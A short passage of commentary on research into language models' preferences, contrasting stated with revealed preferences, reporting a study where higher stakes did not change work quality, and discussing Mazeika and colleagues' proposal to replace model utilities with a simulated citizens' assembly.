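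*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, which are answers to questions about what a model would prefer, rather than revealed preferences, which come from actual choices. It cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that revealed preferences describe models' later behaviour substantially better than stated preferences do.

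In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models produced work with either a high-utility or a low-utility outcome at stake, and judges compared the quality without knowing which was which. Over 8,400 comparisons, the higher stakes had no reliable effect. The outcomes differed widely in fitted utility, so a weak preference between them doesn't easily explain the result. If a person said they cared deeply about saving 60 lives but worked no harder to save them, observers would have reason to doubt either the statement or the effort. The models may also have been doing their best in both cases, so that higher stakes could not have improved their work.

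Mazeika and colleagues don't assume that a coherent utility function is worth keeping. They propose replacing a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census data, and report that this reduced political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. Using an assembly as the standard is a normative assumption about whose values should count, which they could not have derived by measuring the model's own preferences.
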